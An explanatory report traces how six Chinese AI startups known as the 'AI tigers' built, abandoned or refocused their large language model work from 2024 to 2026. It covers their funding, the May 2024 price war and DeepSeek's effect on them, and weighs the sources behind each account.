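# China's "AI tigers": how a group of startups became frontier AI labs alongside the large technology firms, 2024 to 2026

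## The six startups called China's AI tigers, and where the name came from

The "AI tigers" are six Chinese startups that raised large sums in 2023 and 2024 to build their own large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun. Zhipu has used the name Z.ai abroad since 2025. Journalists and investors gave the group its name. The six have no common parent company, and nobody keeps an official list of members.

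In China, the six compete with large firms such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which pay for their models out of existing businesses, and with DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that grew out of a quantitative trading firm. Some of the six are now frontier labs, meaning organisations that train general-purpose models at or near the best performance of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compiled by more than 100 experts, includes Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 among its examples of language systems, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It lists no language model from the other four tigers, though its table gives examples rather than a ranking.

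### Some technical terms

A large language model is a program that has learned, from an enormous body of text, to continue a passage one token at a time. A token may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Labs measure usage in tokens and bill for it by the token.

A model learns its abilities through training rather than having them programmed by hand. It consists of layers of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an algorithm adjusts these weights during training when the model makes mistakes. All the numbers a model learns this way, including its weights, are called parameters, and their count is the usual measure of the model's size.

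Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge corpus. This gives it broad knowledge, but it is still awkward to use and may well answer a question with more questions. Post-training then adapts it for particular work. Developers train it on examples of good answers and often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and each request uses computing power. Most business customers reach a model through an API, a paid connection that lets their own software send text to the lab's servers and get text back.

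Many of the models in this report use a mixture-of-experts design. Parts of the network are split into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. If a layer has 128 experts and uses eight at a time, each token passes through one sixteenth of the experts' parameters. Running the model therefore takes far less computation than its full size would suggest, although the operator still has to hold all 128 experts in memory. This is why labs quote both total and active parameters for such models.

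A lab that releases open weights publishes the trained numbers as files, and anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and alter it without paying for the lab's API. Companies often loosely call this "open source". The *Glossary of Technical Terms* in MiniMax's stock-market listing document defines open source as making the source code public, but a lab can publish weights and keep its training code and data private. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily.

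### How the six began

Zhipu is the oldest. Tsinghua University in Beijing incubated it in June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and in August 2022 the company released GLM-130B, a language model with 130 billion parameters. *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* (Liu and Han, 2025), a cover story for the financial news group Caixin, describes this as China's first self-developed pre-trained large language model. The Chinese version of the story, Liu's *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers*, says only that Zhipu was the first *startup* in the country to release one. This narrower claim is more believable, because Chinese companies and institutes had already produced dozens of large models by then.

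The next startup was MiniMax, which Yan Junjie set up in Shanghai in December 2021 after leaving SenseTime, a company known for image recognition. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* gives the same date. In October 2022 MiniMax launched Glow, an app in which people create AI characters and talk to them. Glow passed five million users within four months, according to TechNode, which covers Chinese technology.

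Two of the six were already operating when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Only the other four date from the surge that ChatGPT set off, though Liu and Han write that all six do. The four started within weeks of one another in spring 2023. Wang Xiaochuan and Ru Liyun, both formerly of the search company Sogou, founded Baichuan in March. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI the same month. Moonshot, led by Yang Zhilin, and StepFun, led by the Microsoft veteran Jiang Daxin, followed in April.

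| Company | Founded | City | Founder | Main model line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | June 2019 | Beijing | Tang Jie, with Zhang Peng as chief executive | GLM |
| MiniMax | December 2021 | Shanghai | Yan Junjie | abab, later the MiniMax M series |
| Baichuan | March 2023 | Beijing | Wang Xiaochuan, with Ru Liyun | Baichuan |
| 01.AI | March 2023 (July in TechNode) | Beijing | Kai-Fu Lee | Yi |
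| Moonshot | April 2023 (March in TechNode) | Beijing | Yang Zhilin | Kimi |
| StepFun | April 2023 | Shanghai | Jiang Daxin | Step |

The 2023 dates come from Liu, and TechNode gives different dates for two of the companies. Founding dates for startups often vary because one writer may count from the founder's announcement and another from the company's registration or public launch. MiniMax's parent company in the Cayman Islands, for example, dates from June 2021, half a year before the founding date usually given for MiniMax.

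### The war of a hundred models

The newcomers joined a crowded contest that Chinese media called 百模大战, the "war of a hundred models". An early use of the phrase is in *“百模大战”抢滩智慧未来* (3 July 2023), a preview of that summer's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in the Shanghai paper Xinmin Evening News. The paper reported that Chinese companies, universities and institutes had released several dozen models and that the war was about to break out. The contenders it named came from Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime, all established companies.

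A month earlier, a research report released at a Beijing technology forum had counted at least 79 Chinese models with more than a billion parameters, according to China Daily's *中国人工智能大模型呈现蓬勃发展态势* (2023). 塔兹鲁特's *法媒:人工智能大模型,中国3年发布79个*, a French article translated by the Chinese site Huanqiu, breaks the total down by year: two models in 2020, 30 in 2021, 28 in 2022 and 19 in the first five months of 2023. By this count, the rush was well under way before ChatGPT. In 2023 the pace rose to an annual rate of roughly 45 models, and new companies backed by venture capital arrived.

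"A hundred" was a figure of speech, and later totals differ. TechNode puts the number of releases at over 300 by the end of 2023, while Jiang's *China's 4 new 'AI tigers'*, in the South China Morning Post, reports government figures from spring 2024 of about 200. The difference is probably in what was counted. TechNode includes specialised models as well as general-purpose ones, and a model can exist without permission to serve the public. By May 2024 Beijing had approved just over 40 models and related applications for public use, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times as *Chinese AI start-ups power ahead in the race to overtake ChatGPT* (2024).

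That report also cited a count of 262 startups trying to produce a Chinese ChatGPT. Many of them were adapting open models such as Meta's Llama, because training one from scratch would have required scarce chips and engineers. Far fewer companies had the resources to train their own, and the press began to call these companies tigers.

### Four tigers, then five, then six

Jiang wrote in spring 2024 that people in China were already talking about "four new AI tigers": Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. The occasion was a funding round that, by local outlets' estimates, had raised Baichuan's value to about $1.8 billion. That made Baichuan, like the other three, a unicorn (a startup worth more than $1 billion).

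Sources disagreed from the start about which startups belonged to the group. In May 2024 The Irish Times also named four leaders, based on recent valuations between $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion, but it listed Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and 01.AI and left out Baichuan. By that December ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, had combined the two lists into five "AI Tigers", out of more than 250 generative AI companies.

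StepFun was the sixth startup to join the group. Caixin's cover story of January 2025 attributes the phrase 大模型六小虎, "six little tigers of large models", to the market, so the nickname was already in use. In the English edition, Liu and Han call them the "Six AI Tigers", without "little". StepFun joined late because it had existed for almost a year before it appeared in public. According to TechNode, many people first heard of it in March 2024, just before the first of these lists came out. It then released eleven models in about ten months.

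Every version of the list rests on a valuation above $1 billion, which is a weaker credential than it sounds. A startup's valuation is based on the price its latest investors paid for a small part of it, so it reflects what a few buyers expected. According to Liu and Han, these investors were judging the companies' potential and products as well as their models.

The other condition, having a model of one's own, usually went unstated but was expensive to meet. An industry source told Liu and Han that a company had to retrain its foundation model (the general-purpose model under its products) every three months to stay competitive, at a cost of around 300 million yuan, or some $40 million, each time. The definition of a company's own model was also somewhat flexible. 01.AI built its Yi models on the architecture of Meta's Llama, as The Irish Times noted. An architecture is a design, and two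 companies can train the same design on different data and end up with different parameters, so using Llama's architecture is far from renaming Meta's model, though the result is not a wholly original system.

DeepSeek met the second condition easily and appears on none of the lists. Liu and Han discuss it in a separate part of their article without explaining why. It was probably left out because the tigers were investors' favourites, identified by their funding rounds, while DeepSeek was funded by its parent, a trading firm, and had no rounds to report. That reason no longer applies. In October 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing. Journalists had already begun to group the companies differently. In July, CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) profiled the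 founders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together as the people leading China's top AI companies. "AI tigers" is best read as a name for the startups that investors rated most highly at the end of 2024, and it is a poor guide to who leads now.

Two similar nicknames cause confusion. Hangzhou's "Six Little Dragons", a phrase that caught on in early 2025, are DeepSeek, the games studio Game Science, the robot makers Unitree and Deep Robotics, the brain-interface company BrainCo and the design-software company Manycore. None of them is a tiger, since four of the tigers have their headquarters in Beijing and two in Shanghai. The "four AI dragons" are an older group: SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu, which made their names in facial and image recognition during the 2010s. Jiang called the 2024 tigers "new" in contrast to this group, and people in the industry call the two waves AI 1.0 and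 AI 2.0. The waves overlap in places. Yan Junjie left SenseTime to join the second wave, and SenseTime also joined it with its own language model.

### The kinds of evidence and their weak points

None of the six publishes a full account of itself, so outsiders rely on partial information of uneven quality. Press interviews are the best source on strategy and motive, but founders tend to give them when they have something to sell. Ru Liyun of Baichuan told Liu and Han that AI doctors could cut error rates to 1%, far below those of human doctors, but the article cites no supporting study. Comparing the startups with Alibaba or Tencent is also difficult, because the large firms can spread the cost of a model across a much bigger business and outsiders cannot reliably separate it out.

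Audited accounts are more reliable, although only companies that have sought a stock-market listing have had to publish them. The usage figures published with them need more caution. MiniMax's *Glossary of Technical Terms* warns that its definitions may not match the industry's. For instance, MiniMax counts monthly active users by adding the devices active on its apps to the accounts that logged in on its websites, so one person who uses both can be counted twice.

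Reports of funding deals are less complete. The Irish Times found that many startups kept some of their rounds secret to hide their resources from competitors. Two investors told the paper what Zhipu was worth but would not say how much it had raised. Baichuan complained to Jiang of "discrepancies" in local coverage of its round.

The main source on how the models work is the labs' own technical reports. These can give a lot of detail about design and almost none about training data, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold what matters most. Release dates are easy to check, but a new version number may mean a new model or a light revision of the old one. Independent tests are not scored by the developer, but they are still subject to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap", meaning that results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how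 useful or risky a system will be in practice.

Career records cover researchers who sign papers or keep public profiles, so they miss many engineers, and they rarely show why someone moved. Official statements and accusations, especially those about smuggled chips and copied models, come from governments and rival companies with a stake in the matter, and the accusers often don't publish their evidence.

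## What reporting and interviews show: how the six startups parted ways

By the autumn of 2024, two of the six tigers had begun to move away from training large general-purpose models from scratch, though investors still treated all six as being in that business. That October KrASIA, which publishes English versions of reports by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, reported that two tigers had shrunk their pre-training teams and shifted the effort to apps. 36Kr didn't name them, but it described one as concentrating on apps for customers abroad, and the other seems to have started out selling to Chinese businesses. These details fit 01.AI and Baichuan, which both publicly changed course within six months.

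36Kr's sources spoke before January 2025, when DeepSeek unsettled the whole industry by releasing R1, a cheap open-weight reasoning model, so R1 played no part in their reasons. The main reason was cost. Elon Musk had estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 might need more than $700 million worth of chips, about the average size of the Chinese companies' recent funding rounds. Investors thought valuations had climbed too high for another round soon. Income was also falling, because open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek had become good enough for many customers to stop paying for closed ones. An account manager at one AI company said that most of the industry had lost half its revenue from business customers in the first half of the year. A startup could save a lot of money by taking someone else's pre-trained model and doing only the post-training. One company had begun moving its best-selling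 product from its own model to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### 01.AI and Baichuan leave the race for large general models

Kai-Fu Lee's plan for 01.AI had been as ambitious as anyone's. In May 2024 he told the Chinese business outlet LatePost that he wanted to build the Microsoft of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The company would train larger Yi models and sell apps built on them in China and abroad. It was rolling out an assistant called Wanzhi that month, and Lee told Fortune (2024) that 01.AI was close to making a profit. Hetzner (2024) reported that in March Lee had told a conference in Hong Kong that a "reckoning" was coming for AI companies that failed to make a profit.

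In a second LatePost interview, published in English as Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), Lee explained why 01.AI gave up its plans for a larger model, Yi-X-Large. Yi-Large, which the company had released in May 2024, turned out to be neither fast nor cheap, so Lee cancelled its successor between May and June. The company worked instead on Yi-Lightning, a mixture-of-experts model launched in October at a thirtieth of GPT-4o's price.

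Lee's reasons were mostly commercial. He said that running 5,000 to 10,000 training chips cost $200 million to $300 million a year, while 01.AI's 2024 revenue was more than 100 million yuan ($14 million). He also thought that the scaling law, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data, was slowing down, and that each extra chip now brought less improvement. He thought very large models would still be useful as "teachers", which label or write training data for smaller models, but a startup could leave building them to a large firm.

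The large firm was Alibaba, one of 01.AI's investors. Most of the people who had trained 01.AI's largest models went to work there, but accounts of the handover differ. According to TechNode (2025), 36Kr reported that 01.AI had laid off its entire pre-training and infrastructure teams in mid-December 2024 and that Alibaba had made them offers by the end of the month. Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* cited sources who said a price had been agreed for about 60 people. Lee denied any sale and said that those who wanted to work on very large models had joined a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud and become Alibaba employees. When LatePost asked whether Alibaba had paid for them, he declined to give details but said that Alibaba had not acquired 01.AI's assets.

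Lee's explanations varied. In October 2024 he told TMTPost (2024) that for the six companies "financing and chips will not be a problem" if they had the talent and the determination to pre-train. By his own later account, he had cancelled Yi-X-Large at least three months earlier. In January 2025 he put limited chips and small funding rounds at the top of his list of difficulties. These statements are barely compatible, since the October remark concerned pre-training in general and 01.AI was still doing some. Two other statements are harder to reconcile. He told LatePost that it had taken only a year to go from believing in the scaling law to doubting it. In the same week, in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, he said that doubt about scaling laws was not the reason for the decision. Both texts are edited translations, which may have sharpened the contrast.

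In January 2025 Lee promised that 01.AI would keep pre-training models up to the size of Yi-Lightning. During that year the company turned to installing DeepSeek's models for businesses, and Lee called 01.AI the first little tiger to embrace DeepSeek fully. Jingxiang Studio's *阶跃星辰：一家AI公司找答案的三年* (2026), a long report on StepFun that the business site Huxiu carried in November, quotes his remark and describes 01.AI as a seller of enterprise applications.

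There is less reporting on Baichuan's retreat. The company had trained general models, sold them mainly to businesses and then added a consumer assistant, Baixiaoying. In April 2025, on Baichuan's second anniversary, its founder Wang Xiaochuan announced in an open letter that it would concentrate on medicine, with models to help doctors and researchers in diagnosis and treatment. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) described this as a way to survive in a market that DeepSeek had transformed.

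DeepSeek probably sped up the change without causing it. Baichuan's co-founder Ru Liyun was already promoting AI doctors in Caixin's cover story of early January 2025, two weeks before R1 came out. If Baichuan was one of the two companies 36Kr left unnamed, it had cut its pre-training team by October 2024.

Wang told reporters in January 2026 that Baichuan held 3 billion yuan in cash and might list its shares as early as 2027, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Founder Signals Possible 2027 IPO* (2026). He expected health care to mature more slowly than other uses of AI. By June 2026, Guo Tian, a columnist on the technology site DoNews, considered both Baichuan and 01.AI out of the competition in general-purpose models (*阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念*, 2026).

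### Moonshot stops buying users

Moonshot set out to combine OpenAI's technical idealism with ByteDance's approach to business, its founder Yang Zhilin said in a February 2024 interview, which appeared in English as ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. Yang was a language researcher and the first author of two well-known papers, one on helping models handle longer texts. Around the Lunar New Year of 2024, the company's chatbot, Kimi, became a hit in China because users could paste in documents of up to two million Chinese characters.

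Moonshot then paid for advertising to gain more users. 36Kr reported that it spent about 30 yuan on each new user from the video site Bilibili. Liu Mo (2026), whose report for the magazine Renwu draws on 100 hours inside the company, put the monthly advertising budget at tens of millions of yuan. This is consistent with the research firm Sacra's estimate of about $100 million for 2024, or some 60 million yuan a month. Liu Mo describes a meeting on Christmas Eve 2024 at which about 20 young employees presented marketing plans to the co-founders until four in the morning. One of them, whose Lunar New Year campaign had already gone through six revisions, was in tears.

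A month later DeepSeek had the public's attention. Moonshot had released Kimi K1.5 on the same day DeepSeek released R1, but few people noticed. In February 2025 Moonshot cut its advertising sharply. Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek's Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget* quotes a vague internal explanation, "external factors and internal strategic changes". Zhang (2025), writing for TMTPost, reports a more flattering explanation from people familiar with the decision, who said the excitement over DeepSeek was bringing Kimi new users for free, so Moonshot had less need to advertise.

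Liu Mo reported that Moonshot's staff spent the annual meeting that spring asking management about DeepSeek. Recruiters asked what to tell a candidate who had offers from both companies. An algorithm engineer told Liu Mo that "in a way, DeepSeek saved us", because it had shown that a little-known Chinese startup could win global respect through the quality of its model alone. Almost everyone at Moonshot now told her that the model mattered most.

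The engineer told this story when Moonshot was doing very well, and records from before R1 show a more gradual change. Pandaily's *Moonshot AI's Yang Zhilin Claims to Have Taken the Initiative* reported in November 2024 that Yang said the company had chosen to drop some lines of business and keep its team small, and that reinforcement learning would become one of the most important directions in AI. Moonshot also released a mathematical reasoning model, K0-math, that month, and KrASIA noted that Yang, once a firm believer in sheer scale, was now stressing reasoning. Kimi K2, the model that restored the company's standing, had been in development since late 2024. But Yang was still calling user retention Kimi's core goal that November, and the advertising continued until the DeepSeek shock. The research programme began before that shock, which seems mainly to have ended the marketing.

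DeepSeek also changed how Moonshot published its work. Kimi had been a closed model, but after R1 Moonshot began releasing its models openly, as The Wire China (2025) reported. This let it reach software developers without advertising. Moonshot started charging for K2 in October 2025, and after K2.5 came out early the next year it told investors that overseas revenue had passed revenue from China, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*. By the time Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, the American coding company Cursor had used Kimi to help build an agent and the delivery firm DoorDash was using it for routine work, Fortune (2026) reported.

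### The revival of summer 2025

Several tigers besides Moonshot were in trouble in the first half of 2025. Most of the six had gone quiet after R1, and by early July about 41% of their staff had marked themselves as open to new jobs on the careers site Maimai. This figure comes from KrASIA's *China's "AI tigers" return to the ring*, a 36Kr report on the weeks around that summer's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The report also describes four of the six as "back in play".

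All four had released new open-weight models within about two months. MiniMax went first, with five days of launches in June. Moonshot published K2 in July, StepFun followed with Step-3 on 25 July, and Zhipu released GLM-4.5 three days later. Baichuan and 01.AI released nothing comparable and stayed away from the conference.

The companies watched one another closely. Zhipu had planned GLM-4.5 as China's answer to Anthropic's Claude 4, an industry source told 36Kr, but Moonshot kept K2 so secret that Zhipu's staff learned its technical details only on release day. K2 was strong at coding and at working as an agent (using software tools to carry out tasks in several steps), the same areas in which Zhipu had wanted to lead. Zhipu sped up the last month of training and brought GLM-4.5 roughly level with K2.

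The four were "back in play" in the sense that people were talking about their models, but their businesses were still far from secure. Some of the praise came from the companies themselves. GLM-4.5, for example, took third place among open models on Zhipu's own leaderboard. Usage on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many different models, is firmer evidence. K2 ranked sixth in the world there on 28 July, and GLM-4.5 entered in twentieth place on its first day. 36Kr said the four had secured "at least a temporary lifeline" and expected more eliminations.

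In 2023 the tigers boasted of parameter counts and mostly kept their models closed. After DeepSeek, openness became the normal way to compete. The tigers published their weights and detailed technical reports because, as an app developer at the conference put it, developers are always a model's first users. Developers soon became paying customers too, and two of the four added selling to developers to their existing businesses.

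### MiniMax and Zhipu add developers to their customers

MiniMax started with entertainment apps. Caixin Global (2025) reports that it followed Glow, its first character app, with Talkie, which became one of the top entertainment apps in the United States, and that it launched a general assistant called Hailuo AI in 2024. In China, its companion app Xingye had about 6.6 million monthly users in December 2024, more than ByteDance's competing app. Yan Junjie therefore had less reason than the other founders to abandon his consumer products.

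The clearest sign that MiniMax was turning towards developers was M1, a language model it published in June 2025. M1 could handle long inputs and use software tools, which matter much more to programmers than to people chatting with AI companions. But in the same five days of launches, MiniMax also released Hailuo 2, a video generator whose clips of diving cats spread online, and KrASIA named video as the field in which MiniMax led.

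MiniMax appears to have kept both its consumer and developer businesses. In April 2026, Lin wrote in *After tech giants, a new cohort of "AI tigers" finds footing* that the company had "leaned further" into consumer products while keeping a platform for developers. Two months later, Guo still attributed its success to consumers and customers abroad. Neither quotes Yan on why MiniMax built the new models. The most likely reason is that the coding market was growing and MiniMax already had a team that trained language models.

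Before Zhipu turned to developers, by contrast, its main customers were government bodies and companies. It wanted to be China's OpenAI and had a consumer app with 25 million users, but much of its business was installing models on clients' own machines (on-premise deployment). Clients with confidential data like this arrangement, but it is laborious for the supplier because each installation needs its own engineers and support, whereas API customers all use the same servers.

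The account manager told 36Kr that Chinese AI companies cut API prices in 2024 to attract customers they hoped to move on to the more profitable installations, and that the results were disappointing. Zhipu's later growth came partly from selling API access itself. Lin reported that its cloud revenue rose 292% in 2025, while revenue from its older on-premise business more than doubled. In June 2026, Guo still described Zhipu primarily as a supplier of private installations to government and business.

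Developers wanted help with programming. By July 2026 software developers around the world were using Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and they told Fortune (2026) that it worked almost as well as the best American models for less money. These customers can easily switch to a competitor's model. Zhipu's shares fell by almost 30% when Moonshot released K3 that month, according to Fortune (2026).

### StepFun: state capital, phones and a halted listing

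StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, has kept to the same research plan from the start. The plan was to build models for single kinds of data, such as text, then combine text, images and sound, and finally build a "world model" that represents how the physical world behaves. Jiang had been a vice-president at Microsoft. According to an account often repeated in Chinese media, he sent Microsoft a ten-page paper in early 2023 urging it to train its own large model, and left when it chose to keep backing OpenAI. Many of his first engineers came from Microsoft and from Megvii, an image-recognition company. Among them was Zhang Xiangyu, a co-author of ResNet, one of the best-known designs for image-recognition networks.

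StepFun has changed its business plan repeatedly. In March 2024 Jiang said that it would focus on consumers and avoid custom work for companies. It launched an assistant, Yuewen, and a role-playing app, Maopaoya, and spent several million yuan a month advertising each. Former employees told Jingxiang Studio that they believed in a "data flywheel", in which users' conversations would improve the model and the better model would attract more users. But the apps attracted too few users, each message cost money to answer, and the team found that entertainment chat did little to improve the model's general abilities. StepFun stopped most of Maopaoya's advertising in December 2024 and closed the app in September 2025.

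StepFun's apps lagged despite the strength of its models. In November 2024 its Step-2 model ranked first in China and fifth in the world on LiveBench, a public test of language models, but neither of its apps came near the top of the download market. Jiang later said that DeepSeek had disproved the argument for paying to attract users by gaining tens of millions of them without advertising. StepFun had reached much the same conclusion a month before DeepSeek released R1.

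StepFun had the money to look for another business. Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, which belongs to the city, and Tencent both joined its December 2024 funding round, according to iFeng's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026). KrASIA reported that the same state investor led another round after Step-3 came out in July 2025, and that Jiang was aiming for annual revenue of 1 billion yuan at the time. Guo puts actual 2025 revenue at about half that. Duan Nan, who had led work on video models, had left with part of the team in June 2025, before Step-3 came out.

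Supplying models to phone makers did grow as a business, though it was close to the kind of work Jiang had once ruled out. StepFun says that by early 2026 its models were running in more than 42 million devices from brands including Oppo, Honor and ZTE. Guo thinks this revenue is safer than API sales. A phone maker has built the model into its product, he reasons, while a developer can switch to a cheaper one in an afternoon. But the phone makers controlled what StepFun's models could do, and most device owners had never heard of the company.

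In January 2026 Yin Qi, a co-founder of Megvii, became StepFun's chairman and took charge of strategy, fundraising and devices, while Jiang kept research and daily operations. In August TechNode's *StepFun Reportedly Separates Its Model and Agent-Device Businesses* (2026) described a reorganisation into two lines, models and devices. In October the company began selling its own 3,999-yuan phone, built around an AI agent that can operate apps for the owner. StepFun now has to pay for hardware, sales and repairs as well as training its next models. It is also in court with former employees over the price at which it wants to buy back their share options.

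A stock-market listing was supposed to help pay for this. In late November, Jingxiang Studio described StepFun as still pressing ahead with one in Hong Kong. On 4 December, Lianhe Zaobao (2026), a Singapore newspaper, reported that StepFun had suspended the plan after the downfall of Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining. Infinigence AI, another startup with money from the city, had reportedly done the same. The newspaper bases the link on the timing and the city's investment in both companies, which doesn't establish that the downfall caused the suspensions. If the link is real, the backing that kept StepFun going in 2025 has become a political risk.

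### Money, products or research leaders

Baichuan had 3 billion yuan nine months after it turned to medicine, so the simplest explanation for the split, that some companies ran out of money, is not literally true of it. At Caixin's figure of 300 million yuan per retraining, that would have paid for ten rounds, with nothing left for salaries. But a company that stops training large models saves what it would have spent on them, so the balance in 2026 is weak evidence of how Baichuan's finances looked to Wang in 2024.

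Lee's version is more convincing. 01.AI still had money, but the next model would have cost far more than the company could hope to earn or raise. Moonshot faced a similar shortage but drew the opposite conclusion. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said in 2026 that it had never had the luxury of simply adding computing power, which had forced it to concentrate on "fundamental research and efficiency". A shortage of money forced all six companies to choose but doesn't explain why they chose differently.

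Weak products explain even less of the split between the startups. StepFun's apps failed, but it went on training large models. Kimi was among the most popular chatbots in China, with 21 million monthly users in December 2024, but Moonshot stopped advertising it within weeks. 01.AI had paying customers abroad but gave up its largest models. The failures did influence the choice of customer, since both Moonshot and StepFun learned that a startup could not outspend ByteDance on advertising.

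The remaining possible explanation is the people in charge of research. Yang, Jiang and Zhipu's Tang Jie came from research, and Yan from an AI company, while Lee was best known as an executive and investor and Wang as the founder of a search business. This difference fits the split between the four and the two better than money or products do. But 01.AI also had able researchers. In the autumn of 2024, TMTPost's interviewer asked Lee how his team had built a model that ranked sixth in the world and first in China. The leaders may have differed less in skill than in what they were willing to give up, which was marketing for Yang and the largest models for Lee. It is hard to conclude more from six cases, and the reasoning risks being circular, because a founder who keeps training models will always look in hindsight like one who believed in research.

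The interviews make this danger worse. Liu Mo spoke to thirty Moonshot employees, with the company's permission, while its valuation was setting records. The story of 01.AI's retreat comes mainly from Lee, who had rumours to deny, and from unnamed people close to the deal. The engineers who moved to Alibaba might tell it differently. StepFun is the only one of the six whose former employees describe its mistakes at length, which may be partly why its path looks the most confused.

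## What comparison between firms shows: DeepSeek and the large technology companies

DeepSeek started out with chips and researchers' time, which the six tigers had to keep raising money for. Its parent, High-Flyer, is a quantitative hedge fund, which trades on the predictions of computer models. By 2023, High-Flyer had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. No other Chinese company outside the technology giants had as many, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng.

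High-Flyer announced its move into large models in April 2023. In Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview from that May, Liang said he had created a separate company for the work because it had no direct connection with finance. DeepSeek is therefore about as old as the four tigers founded that spring. The 2024 interviewers counted seven large-model startups in China, presumably DeepSeek and the six tigers. DeepSeek was the only one of the seven with no consumer app and no outside capital.

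Liang had no plans to raise money soon. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, and named American restrictions on advanced chips as the real difficulty. DeepSeek completed its first external funding round in May 2026, according to The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology.

### The price war of May 2024

DeepSeek also set off the price war that cut into the tigers' income in 2024. On 6 May it released its V2 model, charging 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens sent to the model and 2 yuan per million it generated. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan for Ernie 4.0, as KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* noted.

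V2 was cheap to run because of its design. While generating text, a language model keeps a record of all the earlier tokens in memory, which takes up a lot of room on a chip. DeepSeek's researchers compressed this record to between 5% and 13% of its usual size, so each chip could serve more customers at once. V2 was also a mixture of experts, which lowered its costs further. Liang said that DeepSeek had set the price by adding a small margin to its costs, and that the reaction surprised him.

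| Date in 2024 | Company | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek | V2 | 1 yuan in, 2 yuan out |
| 11 May | Zhipu | GLM-3-Turbo | from 5 yuan to 1 yuan |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao Pro | 0.8 yuan |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Long | from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan |
| 21 May, four hours later | Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | free |
| 22 May | iFlytek | Spark Lite | free |
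| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-Lite | free |

Zhipu was the first to follow with a price cut, but only on an entry-level model. Liang said that Zhipu's models comparable to V2 stayed expensive, and he considered ByteDance the first real follower because it cut the price of its flagship. Fortune (2024) reported ByteDance's claim that its new price was 99% below the industry average for business customers. Zhipu cut prices again in early June, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, denied that this was "a simple price war". After that cut, GLM-4 still cost 100 yuan per million tokens, based on figures in TechNode (2024).

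The free models in the table were mostly small. Tencent cut the price of its larger Hunyuan-Pro by 70%, and iFlytek kept charging 21 yuan per million tokens for its best model, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*. Customers who needed a company's strongest model therefore saved much less than the headlines suggested.

A firm with a cloud business can lose money on a model and still profit from the customer. A retailer that uses a Qwen model to answer its shoppers also needs storage, databases and ordinary servers, and may well rent them from Alibaba too. KrASIA called the models a "storefront" for these other services. The large firms had reason to want more of this business in 2024. Growth in China's corporate cloud market had slowed from 15.9% in the first half of 2023 to 9.5% in the second, and China Telecom had just overtaken Tencent in basic server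 rental, according to Caixin Global (2024).

A startup has little to sell besides its models, and it may rent its servers from the firm that is undercutting it. Lin reported that MiniMax bought $54.9 million of services from Alibaba in the first nine months of 2025. Alibaba could therefore earn money even when a customer chose MiniMax's model over Qwen.

It is less clear whether the large firms profited from the models themselves. KrASIA thought they could, but its example was High-Flyer, whose servers could earn a gross margin of over 70% at full load. High-Flyer had no comparable cloud business, so the example shows that V2 was cheap to run but is weak evidence about Qwen-Long. Liang believed the large firms had much higher costs than DeepSeek and were selling at a loss, as Chinese internet companies had often done to win users.

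Among the tigers, 01.AI did not join the price cuts at first. Kai-Fu Lee said on 21 May that Yi-Large would still cost 20 yuan per million tokens, forty times Alibaba's new price. Five months later, 01.AI was promoting Yi-Lightning's low price.

### What R1 changed for the startups

DeepSeek became famous outside the industry with R1, a reasoning model released on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1 to work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone could download the model, and DeepSeek's assistant was free. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report from that month, linked the assistant to a worldwide fall in technology shares.

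The immediate problem for the tigers was that R1 was free. Businesses could install a strong model without paying DeepSeek, and consumers had a widely discussed free assistant.

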